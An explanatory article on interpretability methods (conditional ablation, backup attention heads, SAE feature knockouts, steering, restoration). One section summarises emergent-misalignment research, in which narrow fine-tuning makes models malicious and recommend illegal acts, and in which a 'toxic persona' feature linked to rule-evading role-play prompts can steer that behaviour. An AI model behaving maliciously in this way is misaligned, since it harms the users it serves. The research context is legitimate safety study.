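1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Remove each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
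3. Remove the whole of S and store the new logits as a second reference.
4. Remove S together with each candidate and measure the change from the second reference.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

A backup head should have a small effect in step 2 and a large one in step 4. An irrelevant head should have a small effect in both, and a head that matters equally in both conditions should score zero.

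The method doesn't need to know the right answer, because it measures the change in all the logits at once. Let vₜ be the change in the logit of token t, pₜ the probability of that token in the intact model, and v̄ the average change weighted by those probabilities. The size of an effect is then the average over prompts of

E = Σ pₜ (vₜ − v̄)² (the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary)

This is the variance of the logit changes. It excludes any change that is the same for every token, since that wouldn't affect the output probabilities, and it gives little weight to tokens that are very unlikely under the intact model.

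The procedure takes 283 ablated runs per prompt. Measuring each candidate's interaction with each name mover separately takes 567 and misses interactions among three or more heads, which the procedure includes. On one GPU, scoring GPT-2 small with 48 prompts took about six seconds, and scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

### Why a dormant backup leaves no trace

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score that examines one part at a time in the intact model. Their construction amounts to this small example:

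Y = q + (1 − q) × b

Here q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1 unless someone removes the backup. A third part, n, also has an activation of 1 but isn't in the formula.

| Removed | Y |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| Primary set | 1 |
| Primary set and n | 1 |
| Primary set and b | 0 |

In the intact model, b and n have the same activation and the same single effect, zero. They also have the same gradient, because Y changes with b at the rate 1 − q, which is zero while the primary set is present. Any score calculated from only these three quantities therefore gives b and n the same rating. Once the primary set is removed, b has an effect of 1 and n still has none.

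The proof does not rule out finding backups in the intact model by comparing parts with one another. In the example, the rate at which Y changes with b depends on q, and a researcher could detect this from the curvature of Y without removing anything. Real backups are also usually active in the intact model. The eight in GPT-2 small have single effects that add up to 0.37, and on average they attend to the indirect object's name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by that attention alone identifies the backups very well, but a researcher must already know what the backups should attend to.

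### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their ranking put the eight backup heads named by Wang and colleagues above the other 133 candidates. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | Model in which it is measured | ROC-AUC |
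|---|---|---|
| Size of the single effect | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth of the effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects | Both | 0.984 |

Comparing each head's importance with and without the name movers improves the ranking much more than removing the name movers alone. After the removal, heads that were already important still rank highly, and subtracting their original importance removes most of them from the top of the ranking.

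Despite the ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the eight backups are in the top eight, and about six are in the top twenty. One reason may be that E squares the changes. An effect that grows from 2.0 to 2.1 adds 0.41 to the score, while one that grows from 0 to 0.6 adds 0.36, so the subtraction favours heads that were already strong. Dividing the two effects avoids this and puts all eight backups in the top twenty. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference, partly because a ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is near zero.

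The choice of primary set matters a lot. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. Using these sets instead of the name movers lowered the average ROC-AUC to 0.40, so a disturbance of similar size isn't enough to make the backups stand out. The four induction heads gave 0.36, even though they belong to the same circuit and removing them does far more damage.

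The main test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. It contained five heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little directly. On this list, CoAx scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444. CoAx's score is good evidence for the method, but single ablation's is less informative because the list included only heads with a small direct contribution.

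To test whether the selected heads carry the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. Any further loss measures how much their response had been helping. The further loss was 0.57 for the known backups, 0.90 for the top eight heads by growth, 0.27 for eight random heads, and 1.36 for the top eight from a gradient method, which included none of the known backups. This again suggests that much of the repair runs through other heads.

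The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the growth score had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten others. Removing the ten heads with the most growth always did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. But choosing the ten by a gradient score from the intact model gave an average of 6.9 times, and in three of the eight models, choosing them by single ablation did more damage than choosing them by growth. Damage is also an imperfect test of whether a head is a backup, since a head can be important without being one.

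### Backups that do not grow

Wang and colleagues had described only four of the eight backups as behaving much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all eight one by one and found that three of those four hardly changed when the name movers were removed.

| Backup | Resembles a name mover | Effect in the intact model | Growth after removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | yes | +0.11 | −0.02 |
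| L10H1 | yes | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | yes | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | yes | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| L9H7 | no | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| L11H9 | no | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| L10H2 | no | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 | no | −0.36 | +0.60 |

More than half of the total growth comes from L11H2, which harms the task in the intact model but helps once the name movers are removed.

The architecture explains part of this. The name movers are heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing the name movers doesn't change the output of L9H0 or L9H7. Their effects can grow only if later layers use that output differently. L10H10 and L10H1 come after the two name movers in layer 9, so their outputs could change, and their lack of growth needs another explanation.

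Gong and colleagues ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from a prompt with other names. Zeroing tends to shrink the stream, and normalisation then magnifies whatever remains, which could make a head's effect grow even if the head does nothing new. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its values from the intact model, the backups still kept 81% of their growth on average. Replacing head outputs with means, random noise or the output from a random prompt and position also gave ROC-AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97. The replacement value therefore probably isn't the main cause, although none of these tests used a matching prompt for each sentence.

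The difference in metrics seems a more likely cause. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the logit difference between the two names, while CoAx measures changes across the whole vocabulary. For each of the eight backup heads, less than 1% of the effect CoAx measured was in the difference between the names. So a head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally relative to all other words could show a large increase in effect under CoAx but none in the logit difference.

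The results may also conflict less than they appear to. Half of the backups fell outside Gong and colleagues' top eight, so their ranking could hold even if some backups did not grow. The backup they describe in most detail is L10H6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21. It is also the only name-mover-like head that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found to grow. Measuring every head with both replacement values and both metrics would show whether the results conflict.

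### Steering as a substitute

The direct evidence for SAE features is thinner. Danilov and colleagues looked for features that separate three ways of generating text in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google: answering as the Assistant, playing a persona such as a robot or a talking dog, and writing a story. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. They blamed splitting and the presence of the same information at other tokens, and they switched to steering, which adds a feature's direction to the stream at every token:

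x′ = x + α × m × v

Here v is the feature's direction, m is its highest strength in their data, and α is 2 or −2. A feature counted as having an effect if, in at least two of six groups, the text of at least 10 of 12 replies changed consistently. One set of features made personas talk like the Assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that they were an AI.

Danilov and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary check, so it is hard to know how general the failure was. Their explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that the model didn't depend on those features. A feature can be active during a behaviour and have an effect when steered even if the intact model hardly uses it.

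Steering avoids some false negatives but produces false positives. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the same test at layers 9, 17 and 22. An effect alone is therefore weak evidence. The kind of effect was more informative, since no random direction made the model behave like the Assistant.

Negative steering isn't a knockout either, since α = −2 subtracts twice the feature's highest strength, even at tokens where the feature is silent.

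Danilov and colleagues negatively steered two layer 9 features linked to speaking as a character, and the effect was strongest when they steered both at once. A natural next experiment would be to remove each feature at every token, and then both together. If only removing both made the personas sound like the Assistant, the features would be substitutes for each other, which steering alone can't establish.

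### Removing a direction from everything that carries it

A feature can be causally important even when no single unit that tracks it is important. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, reports this pattern in a language model with 125 million parameters. Part of each feed-forward (MLP) layer consists of units that compute logical combinations such as "A and B" or "A but not B". Some of these units can be interpreted without an SAE. According to Oskin, the model uses the features that these units track, although each unit is redundant on its own. The units are closer to neurons than to SAE features, and the architecture is unusual, so the result is best taken as an example of what can happen.

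In such cases, a researcher can remove the shared direction instead of one of its carriers. If v is a unit vector, direction ablation is:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

The dot product v · x measures the activation's total component along v, whichever features, neurons or heads contributed to it. Suppose two SAE features have strengths of 3 and 2, and their directions have a dot product of 0.8. Ignoring everything else in x, the amount along the first direction is 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Knocking out the first feature removes 3 and leaves 1.6, which may be enough for the later layers to produce the same output. Direction ablation removes all 4.6, along with anything the SAE's error term contributes.

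Direction ablation applied at every token and after every layer also removes copies of the signal at other tokens and prevents later layers from restoring it along the same direction. The model can still use the information if it is also encoded in a second direction.

Direction ablation is also less specific than a knockout. In the example, it weakens the second feature, which may have another function. A useful control for this is to remove other directions along which the activations vary about as much. Direction ablation also removes any constant component along v that all prompts share. Setting v · x to its average over ordinary text, instead of zero, avoids this.

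### Grouping features that are active together

A researcher can also find likely substitutes first and then ablate them as a set. Features that carry the same information should often be active together, so the researcher can group features whose strengths correlate across many prompts.

Gong and colleagues tried this idea on attention heads. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers in the intact model. This ranking identified the backup heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as good as CoAx. But part of this success came from depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers, where heads tend to be active together. Within those layers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.78, compared with 0.91 for CoAx.

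The group also behaved differently from the known backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers with each selection of eight heads, and compared the logit difference on each prompt with its value after removing the name movers and the known backups. On average it differed by 1.79 for the heads chosen by co-activation, 0.99 for those chosen by growth and 1.24 for random heads. Being active together is thus a reason to test a group, and the ablation has to show whether its members replace one another. (The 0.99 is not a close match either, given that removing all eleven known heads lowers the difference by only 1.30.)

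Grouping SAE features by correlation can produce false groups and miss real ones. Features for the sentence template are active together on every IOI prompt, but they aren't substitutes for one another. If an SAE has split a concept into features that cover different inputs, those features are never active together, so correlation won't group them. Comparing their directions may work better, since features that split one concept often point in similar directions. A fully dormant feature, which has zero activation in the intact model, can't be grouped by correlation either.

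### Finding the primary set

Conditional ablation can find silent features, but it needs a primary set to start from. Gong and colleagues took theirs from Wang and colleagues' circuit, and they list the need for a known set as a limitation. The set doesn't have to be complete, since a single name mover was enough for an ROC-AUC of 0.94. Wrongly included heads matter more than missing ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the figure to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. The method also produces a ranking for any set, so a researcher can't tell from the output that the set was wrong.

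One way to find a primary set is to rank parts by the altered-input effect, measured by restoring one part at a time in an altered run. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads this way, the three name movers ranked first, second and third, compared with 12th, 142nd and 10th by the effects of ordinary single knockouts. Ranking by the altered-input effect would therefore have found the right set without knowledge of the circuit, but this method works only for parts that can affect the output without much help from others.

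The loop skips features whose strength is zero in the intact model, which may include a dormant backup. To apply the method to features, the researcher therefore has to recalculate feature strengths in every later layer after removing the primary set, and add any newly active features to the list.

Gradients can reduce the number of exact knockouts needed. Gong and colleagues used gradients to estimate each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, then ranked the heads by the difference. With this ranking, plain attribution patching reached an ROC-AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.650 when it used only the intact model. A similar comparison could screen all of a model's features in a few runs per prompt, so that only the top candidates need exact conditional knockouts. Nobody has yet shown how well this works for SAE features.

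A conditional search can fail to find backups that exist. If three parts can each do the whole job, removing one and then another has no effect, because the third still does it. A researcher who suspects several backups therefore has to remove the primary set and then remove the candidates in groups.

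## From a measured effect to a named mechanism

A reliable effect, whether it appears in a single knockout or only after a backup is removed too, shows that the model's output depends on a feature, but not what the feature does. "Removing feature 4616 makes the forecasts worse" is a measurement, while "feature 4616 detects sudden jumps" is a claim about a mechanism and needs further tests.

Feature 4616 comes from Chronos-T5-Large, a model that forecasts time series such as readings from electrical equipment. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features each on several layers of the model and ran 392 single-feature knockouts in three of them. The metric was the CRPS, an error score for probabilistic forecasts, so a rise means a worse forecast.

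| Encoder layer | Knockouts | Median rise in error | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| 23, with more data | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

All 392 knockouts increased the error. Mishra concludes that the model uses every one of these features, but since they all pass this test, it can't distinguish between them.

The last row also suggests a more mundane explanation, that reconstruction damage could account for nearly all of each effect in this layer. The 200 effects are very close together, with a standard deviation of 0.03 around 2.37. By Mishra's description, the ablated runs apparently left out the SAE's error term while the baseline was the original model, which is the mistake described earlier. A second experiment also fits this explanation. The error stayed almost the same as Mishra removed more features from the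 layer, up to 200 at once (3.59 at the start and 3.58 at the end).

Feature 4616, in layer 11, stands out even so, with an effect about 30 times the median. Oddly, removing 64 features of that layer together brought the error to only 25.32, less than removing 4616 alone. If 4616 was among the 64, as seems likely, removing the others must have offset much of the damage. (These runs used only four sampled forecasts per series, so noise may also have contributed.)

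Mishra describes layer 11 as a centre for detecting change because 1,024 of its features correlate with upward jumps in artificial series. This correlation is evidence about when the features are active. The knockouts measured average error on one benchmark, so they don't show whether removing feature 4616 harms forecasts of jumps more than other forecasts.

### Specificity and the width of the name

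The most useful specificity tests for choosing a mechanism's name compare the target behaviour with closely related behaviours, because the results determine how broad the name can be.

Suppose a researcher calls a feature "French" because it is active on French text. The name suggests that removing the feature should harm writing French, reading it and translating from it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* tests several of these abilities in Gemma 3. Removing one French feature suppressed French output but left comprehension of French and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, intact. "Promotes output in French" is therefore a better name. Testing only French writing and MMLU would have made the effect look specific to French without revealing that the original name was too broad.

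The paper concludes that such ablations change what a model tends to say but not what it knows. The results for this feature support that conclusion, but the model may have backups for comprehension that it lacks for production. In that case, the feature could contribute to both, and removing it would harm only production. The narrower name is safe either way because it describes only the effect found in the experiment.

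### When a label and an effect disagree

Researchers usually label a feature from the inputs that activate it most or from the concept whose direction it resembles. Neither method involves removing the feature, so the label is a prediction that a knockout can test.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested such matches in a toy network whose true features are known. The network squeezes 32 input features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network and paired each true feature with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. Bal measured closeness by the absolute value of the cosine, which is 1 when two directions lie on the same line. Bal then presented each true feature alone, removed the paired SAE feature and measured the change in the network's output.

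In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 partners were causally inert. They were never active when the true feature was present, so removing them did nothing. In a good SAE, 2 of 22 were inert.

The paper's abstract presents the 17 as features that had passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine of at least 0.90. This seems to be a mistake. Poor SAEs of this kind reached the standard for only about 11% of the true features on average, and Bal singles out just one of the 17 as having passed it. A later rerun gives a fairer comparison:

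| SAE | Matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Inert matches |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The two inert matches in the good SAE had cosines above 0.999. Both came from pairs of true features that point in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE had learned only one feature for each line, and an SAE feature can be active only in the positive direction. One of these SAE features was active whenever true feature 1 was present and never for true feature 8, although it lay almost exactly along the line they share.

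Keeping the sign of the cosine would have exposed both cases without any ablation. Checking whether the feature is active on the relevant inputs also takes very little compute, and it catches inert matches that have other causes. Bal applied the same check to a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Seven had a match, even with the match threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often matches are inert in real models.

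The inert features could still steer the network. When Bal pushed the shared feature in its negative direction, the output for true feature 8 rose and the other outputs hardly changed.

### Singling out a persona feature

Work on emergent misalignment shows how researchers can search a very large dictionary and then test the candidates singly. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied it at OpenAI in the company's model GPT-4o. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the IOI study.) They used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer, and narrowed the list as follows:

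1. Train copies of the model on bad advice, and measure how much each feature's average strength rises on 44 test prompts.
2. Keep the 1,000 features that rise most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these separately, and keep the features that produce the most malicious answers.
4. Repeat the steering with a strength adjusted to each feature, so that at most 10% of the answers are incoherent.
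5. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction, and check that they become less malicious.

Ten features remained. The strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. The OpenAI team named it the "toxic persona" feature.

The feature is numbered 10 because it ranked tenth in the first step, which sorted features by how much their activation rose during training. None of the nine features ranked above it made the final ten. The other nine features in the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a shortlist of 100 would have missed six of the ten. The rise in activation was useful for discarding two million features but a poor guide to which of the remaining ones mattered.

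Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. These differences, which a single misalignment score would have hidden, also fit the labels, because a villain has no particular reason to get facts wrong, while a satirist often says false things on purpose.

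Two results limit how much the toxic persona feature can explain. Each misaligned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched what any single feature produced, so several features probably act together. Some models trained on human-written answers became slightly misaligned, and rather incoherent, though the toxic persona feature was not very active. The evidence therefore applies to misalignment from training on synthetic bad advice and code, and other kinds of misalignment may have other causes.

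A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, links several of the features whose activations fell most during the same training to aligned behaviour. The original search could not have found them because it kept only features whose activations rose. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that single features gave similar control in four open-weight models, producing misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in models that had been well behaved.

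All of this is steering, which in Bal's toy network worked even with features that had no effect when knocked out. Setting the toxic persona feature to zero in a misaligned model would test whether that model depends on it, and removing all ten together would show how much of the misalignment they account for.

### Restoring one feature

Restoration tests whether a feature is enough to bring back a behaviour when related features are missing. The researcher removes a set S that contains feature i, then runs the model again with i back at its normal strength and the rest of S still absent:

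recovery of i = (Y with all of S except i removed − Y(S)) / (Y(none) − Y(S))

For the invented features A and B from the first section, Y is 4.0 in the intact model and 1.0 with both removed. Restoring only A brings Y to 3.8, a recovery of 2.8/3.0 = 93%. Restoring only B brings it to 3.7, a recovery of 90%. The two recoveries add up to 183% because either feature alone can produce nearly all of the effect.

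How much a high recovery means depends on S. If S contains only feature i, the recovery is always 100%. The test is demanding when S contains everything that plausibly carries the same information as feature i. The altered-input effect is the extreme case, where everything except the restored part comes from another prompt.

Unlike steering, restoration returns the feature to the strength it has on that prompt, at the tokens where it is normally active. In the persona study, a closer equivalent to restoration would be to set the feature in the original model to the strengths it has in a misaligned one, and see whether the answers turn malicious.

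Experiments that add a component back need random controls, as removal experiments do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests both removal and addition for the same small group of directions, and compares each with an equal number of random directions. Restoration can also help judge claims that a model has forgotten something. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applies it to models trained to unlearn information, to find out whether the information is gone or only suppressed.

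### Varying the strength

If a feature promotes a behaviour, removing it should weaken the behaviour and strengthening it should usually do the opposite. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, used this pattern to look for features that make a model start translating. They searched in four settings that varied the languages of the text, the translation and the instruction. Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B each had 22 features that turned up in all four settings. On 862 new examples, the researchers set each feature to zero or doubled it at the last token of the prompt. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. The intact models scored between about 63 and 78 in these settings.

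| Feature | Change in quality when removed | Change when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | −0.5 to −5.9 | +2.3 to +5.2 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | −3.3 to −4.2 | +0.6 to +2.2 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −10.5 to −19.7 | −1.4 to −6.4 |

Nguyen and colleagues accept only the first two as translation switches, one in each model. Most of the other features had small or inconsistent effects. But removing feature 273 did far more harm than removing any other candidate in Gemma 3, so a researcher who ranked the features by single knockouts would have chosen it.

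The doubling test makes it unlikely that 273 is a simple switch for translation, but it doesn't rule out an important role. In the earlier curve Y = 4f − f², with f = 2 in the intact model, removing the feature lowers Y from 4 to 0, and so does doubling it, even though the feature supplies all of Y at its normal strength. A feature that is already at its best level will always fail a doubling test. Testing several strengths between zero and twice the normal level would be more informative than testing only the end points, because it would show whether the decline is gradual on both sides. For the two accepted features, Nguyen and colleagues tried a range of strengths, and quality usually peaked at two to three times the normal strength before levelling off or falling.

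To find out what the change in quality consisted of, they used an automatic check of the output's language to measure how often Gemma 2 failed to produce a translation. With English text, English instructions and Chinese as the target, it failed 35.6% of the time. Removing feature 5717 raised this to 52.9%, and doubling the feature lowered it to 21.9%. "Helps to start a translation" therefore describes the feature better than "improves translation". The feature helps only partly, since nearly half of the outputs still passed the check without it. Doubling it barely changed scores for summarising or recognising names, so it isn't a general aid to working in other languages.

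Setting a feature to a negative value, as in the story-writing experiment, does more than knock it out. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that setting biology features to zero did not effectively remove knowledge, and that the features had to take negative values. Removing knowledge this way therefore doesn't show that the model relied on those features.

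### Tracing the effect through later features

A mechanism has steps, so a good name for one should let a researcher predict what happens next in the model. After a knockout, the researcher can measure the feature strengths in later layers and list those that changed, as Kendiukhov did in Geneformer. Such lists are long, and many of the changes make no difference to the output.

To find out whether a later feature m passes on the effect of feature i, the researcher removes i and puts m back to the strength it had in the intact run:

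x″ = x′ + (fₘ − f′ₘ)vₘ

Here x′ is the activation at m's layer after removing i, fₘ and f′ₘ are m's strengths before and after the removal, and vₘ is m's direction. Suppose removing i lowers Y by 1.2, but by only 0.4 when m is held in this way. Then about 0.8 of the effect depends on the change in m. If holding m makes no difference, the change in m was probably a by-product.

Later features can interact, so their individual shares of the effect may not add up to the whole. A researcher who wants to claim that the effect passes through two later features should hold each one fixed separately, then both together.

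### New prompts and another SAE

New prompts should differ from the old ones in ways relevant to the proposed name. Nguyen and colleagues tested their two accepted features in 23 language combinations, including some without English. Removal lowered translation quality in all 23 for Gemma 2 and in 22 for Gemma 3, which supports a name that doesn't mention a particular language.

Another SAE tests whether the feature belongs to the model or only to one dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran this test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into lists of numbers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Li then took 128 features from each and matched every one to a feature in each of the other four by direction, which gave 2,560 pairs. For each pair, Li removed the original feature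 from the network, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the output:

output error = size² of the difference between the two changes / size² of the original change

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a match with exactly the right effect at half the size just passes.

| Network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other SAEs |
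|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so chance can't explain the passes. Li had developed the test on a fourth setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, where 41% of the pairs passed. Compared with that setting, halving the SAE raised the share to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. So whether a feature reappears in another SAE depends heavily on dictionary size and layer.

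Similar directions were not enough. At layer 6, 512 pairs were closely matched both in direction and in the weights that determine when the features are active, yet 208 of them failed. Li shows why by comparing what the two features contribute at their own layer:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all parts of the images, and r is the overall strength of the match relative to the original. If the directions and overall strengths are identical (c = r = 1) but ρ is 0.8, the error is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the pair fails under the same limit of 0.25. The features point the same way but are too often active on different parts of an image. This quick check was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers can use it to screen pairs and run the full test only on features they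 intend to name.

Splitting of the original feature into several in the second SAE explains few of the failures. Li tried to imitate each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE, and at layer 6 the number of passes rose only from 304 to 345.

The effect measured with the first SAE is still valid after a failure, since subtracting that vector did change the output, but the claim should mention the SAE. Li also hoped to learn whether matched features keep the same meaning, but could name fewer than one feature in ten using object labels for the images.

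### What each pattern of effects permits

The tests above start from a feature with a known effect. Before choosing a test, a researcher can compare the effect of ablating that feature alone with the effect of ablating a set that includes it. In the table, "large" means clearly above both a margin chosen in advance and the effect of matched random controls.

| Single effect | Joint effect | Permitted claim | Next experiment |
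|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The intact model relies on this feature, and the set matters. Other members may be idle. | Remove the set without this feature, then test specificity. |
| Large | Small | The intact model relies on this feature. The small joint effect doesn't count against it. | Knock out the other members singly and look for negative effects. |
| Small | Large | The set matters. This feature's part in it is unknown. | Remove the feature after the others, and test it in pairs. |
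| Small | Small | This test found no reliance on the feature or the set. | Check the activity, metric, tokens and sample size, then try conditional ablation. |

None of the four is enough to name a mechanism, because the knockout and set-ablation effects both measure the same behaviour. The name depends on what else the ablations change and what they leave unchanged.

### An invented case from start to finish

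A language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. A researcher wants to know which features at one middle layer the model uses to represent the subject as plural. The metric Y is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and it averages 3.0 on such sentences. The researcher ablates features at the last token before the verb.

The researcher knocks out each of the 70 active features on 100 prompts, corrects for the 70 tests, and compares the effects with those of matched random features. Three features pass, and the researcher measures their effects again on 100 new prompts.

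| Removed | Y | Drop in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | – |
| P | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Q | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| R | 3.3 | −0.3 |
| P and Q | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| P, Q and R | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The pair test gives an interaction of 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.4 = +0.8. Removing P raises the effect of Q from 0.4 to 1.2, so Q can replace part of what P does. The set test gives a smaller drop than the pair test because R works against "are", and removing it offsets part of the drop. Removing matched random sets of three features lowers Y by only 0.1 on average. "Are" still leads by 0.9 after P, Q and R are all removed, so something else also favours the plural verb. It might be another feature, information at other tokens or the SAE's error term.

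Restoring P alone after the set test brings Y back to 2.9, a recovery of 2.0/2.1 = 95%. Restoring Q alone brings Y back to 2.1, a recovery of 57%, so P is the better candidate for a name.

The texts that activate P most strongly are full of plural nouns, so its provisional label is "plural noun". The researcher checks the label with four kinds of sentence.

| Beginning of the sentence | Strength of P | Effect of removing P |
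|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The key to the cabinet | 0 | 0 |

Feature P responds to the subject and hardly at all to the other noun, so its label was wrong. "Plural subject" fits better but may still be too broad. Removing P lowers the lead of "were" over "was" by 1.1 and of "have" over "has" by 1.0. It lowers the lead of "they" over "it" in the next sentence by only 0.1, so the name should mention verbs but not pronouns.

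Halving P's normal strength gives a Y of 2.5, and doubling it gives 3.4, so the effect grows with P's strength but begins to level off. Removing P also weakens V, a later-layer feature that is active before plural verbs, from 4.0 to 2.2. With V held at 4.0, removing P lowers Y by 0.4 instead of 1.2, so about two thirds of the effect depends on V.

The researcher then tries a new kind of sentence, such as "The keys that the guard lost", and the effect of P is 0.9. In four SAEs trained from other seeds, removing the feature that matches P lowers Y by 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The first three also pass Li's test, but the fourth fails it.

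"P is the model's plural feature" would be too broad, given the result for pronouns. "The model needs P to choose a plural verb" would be false, because "are" keeps an average lead of 1.8 without it. The researcher writes:

> At this layer, on the token before the verb, feature P signals that the subject is plural and raises the logits of plural verbs, mainly through feature V. In the two kinds of sentence tested, removing P lowers the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.9 to 1.2 logits. Feature Q can partly replace P. Removing P, Q and R together still leaves a lead of 0.9 logits, whose source we have not identified. Three of four other SAEs contain a feature with nearly the same effect as P.
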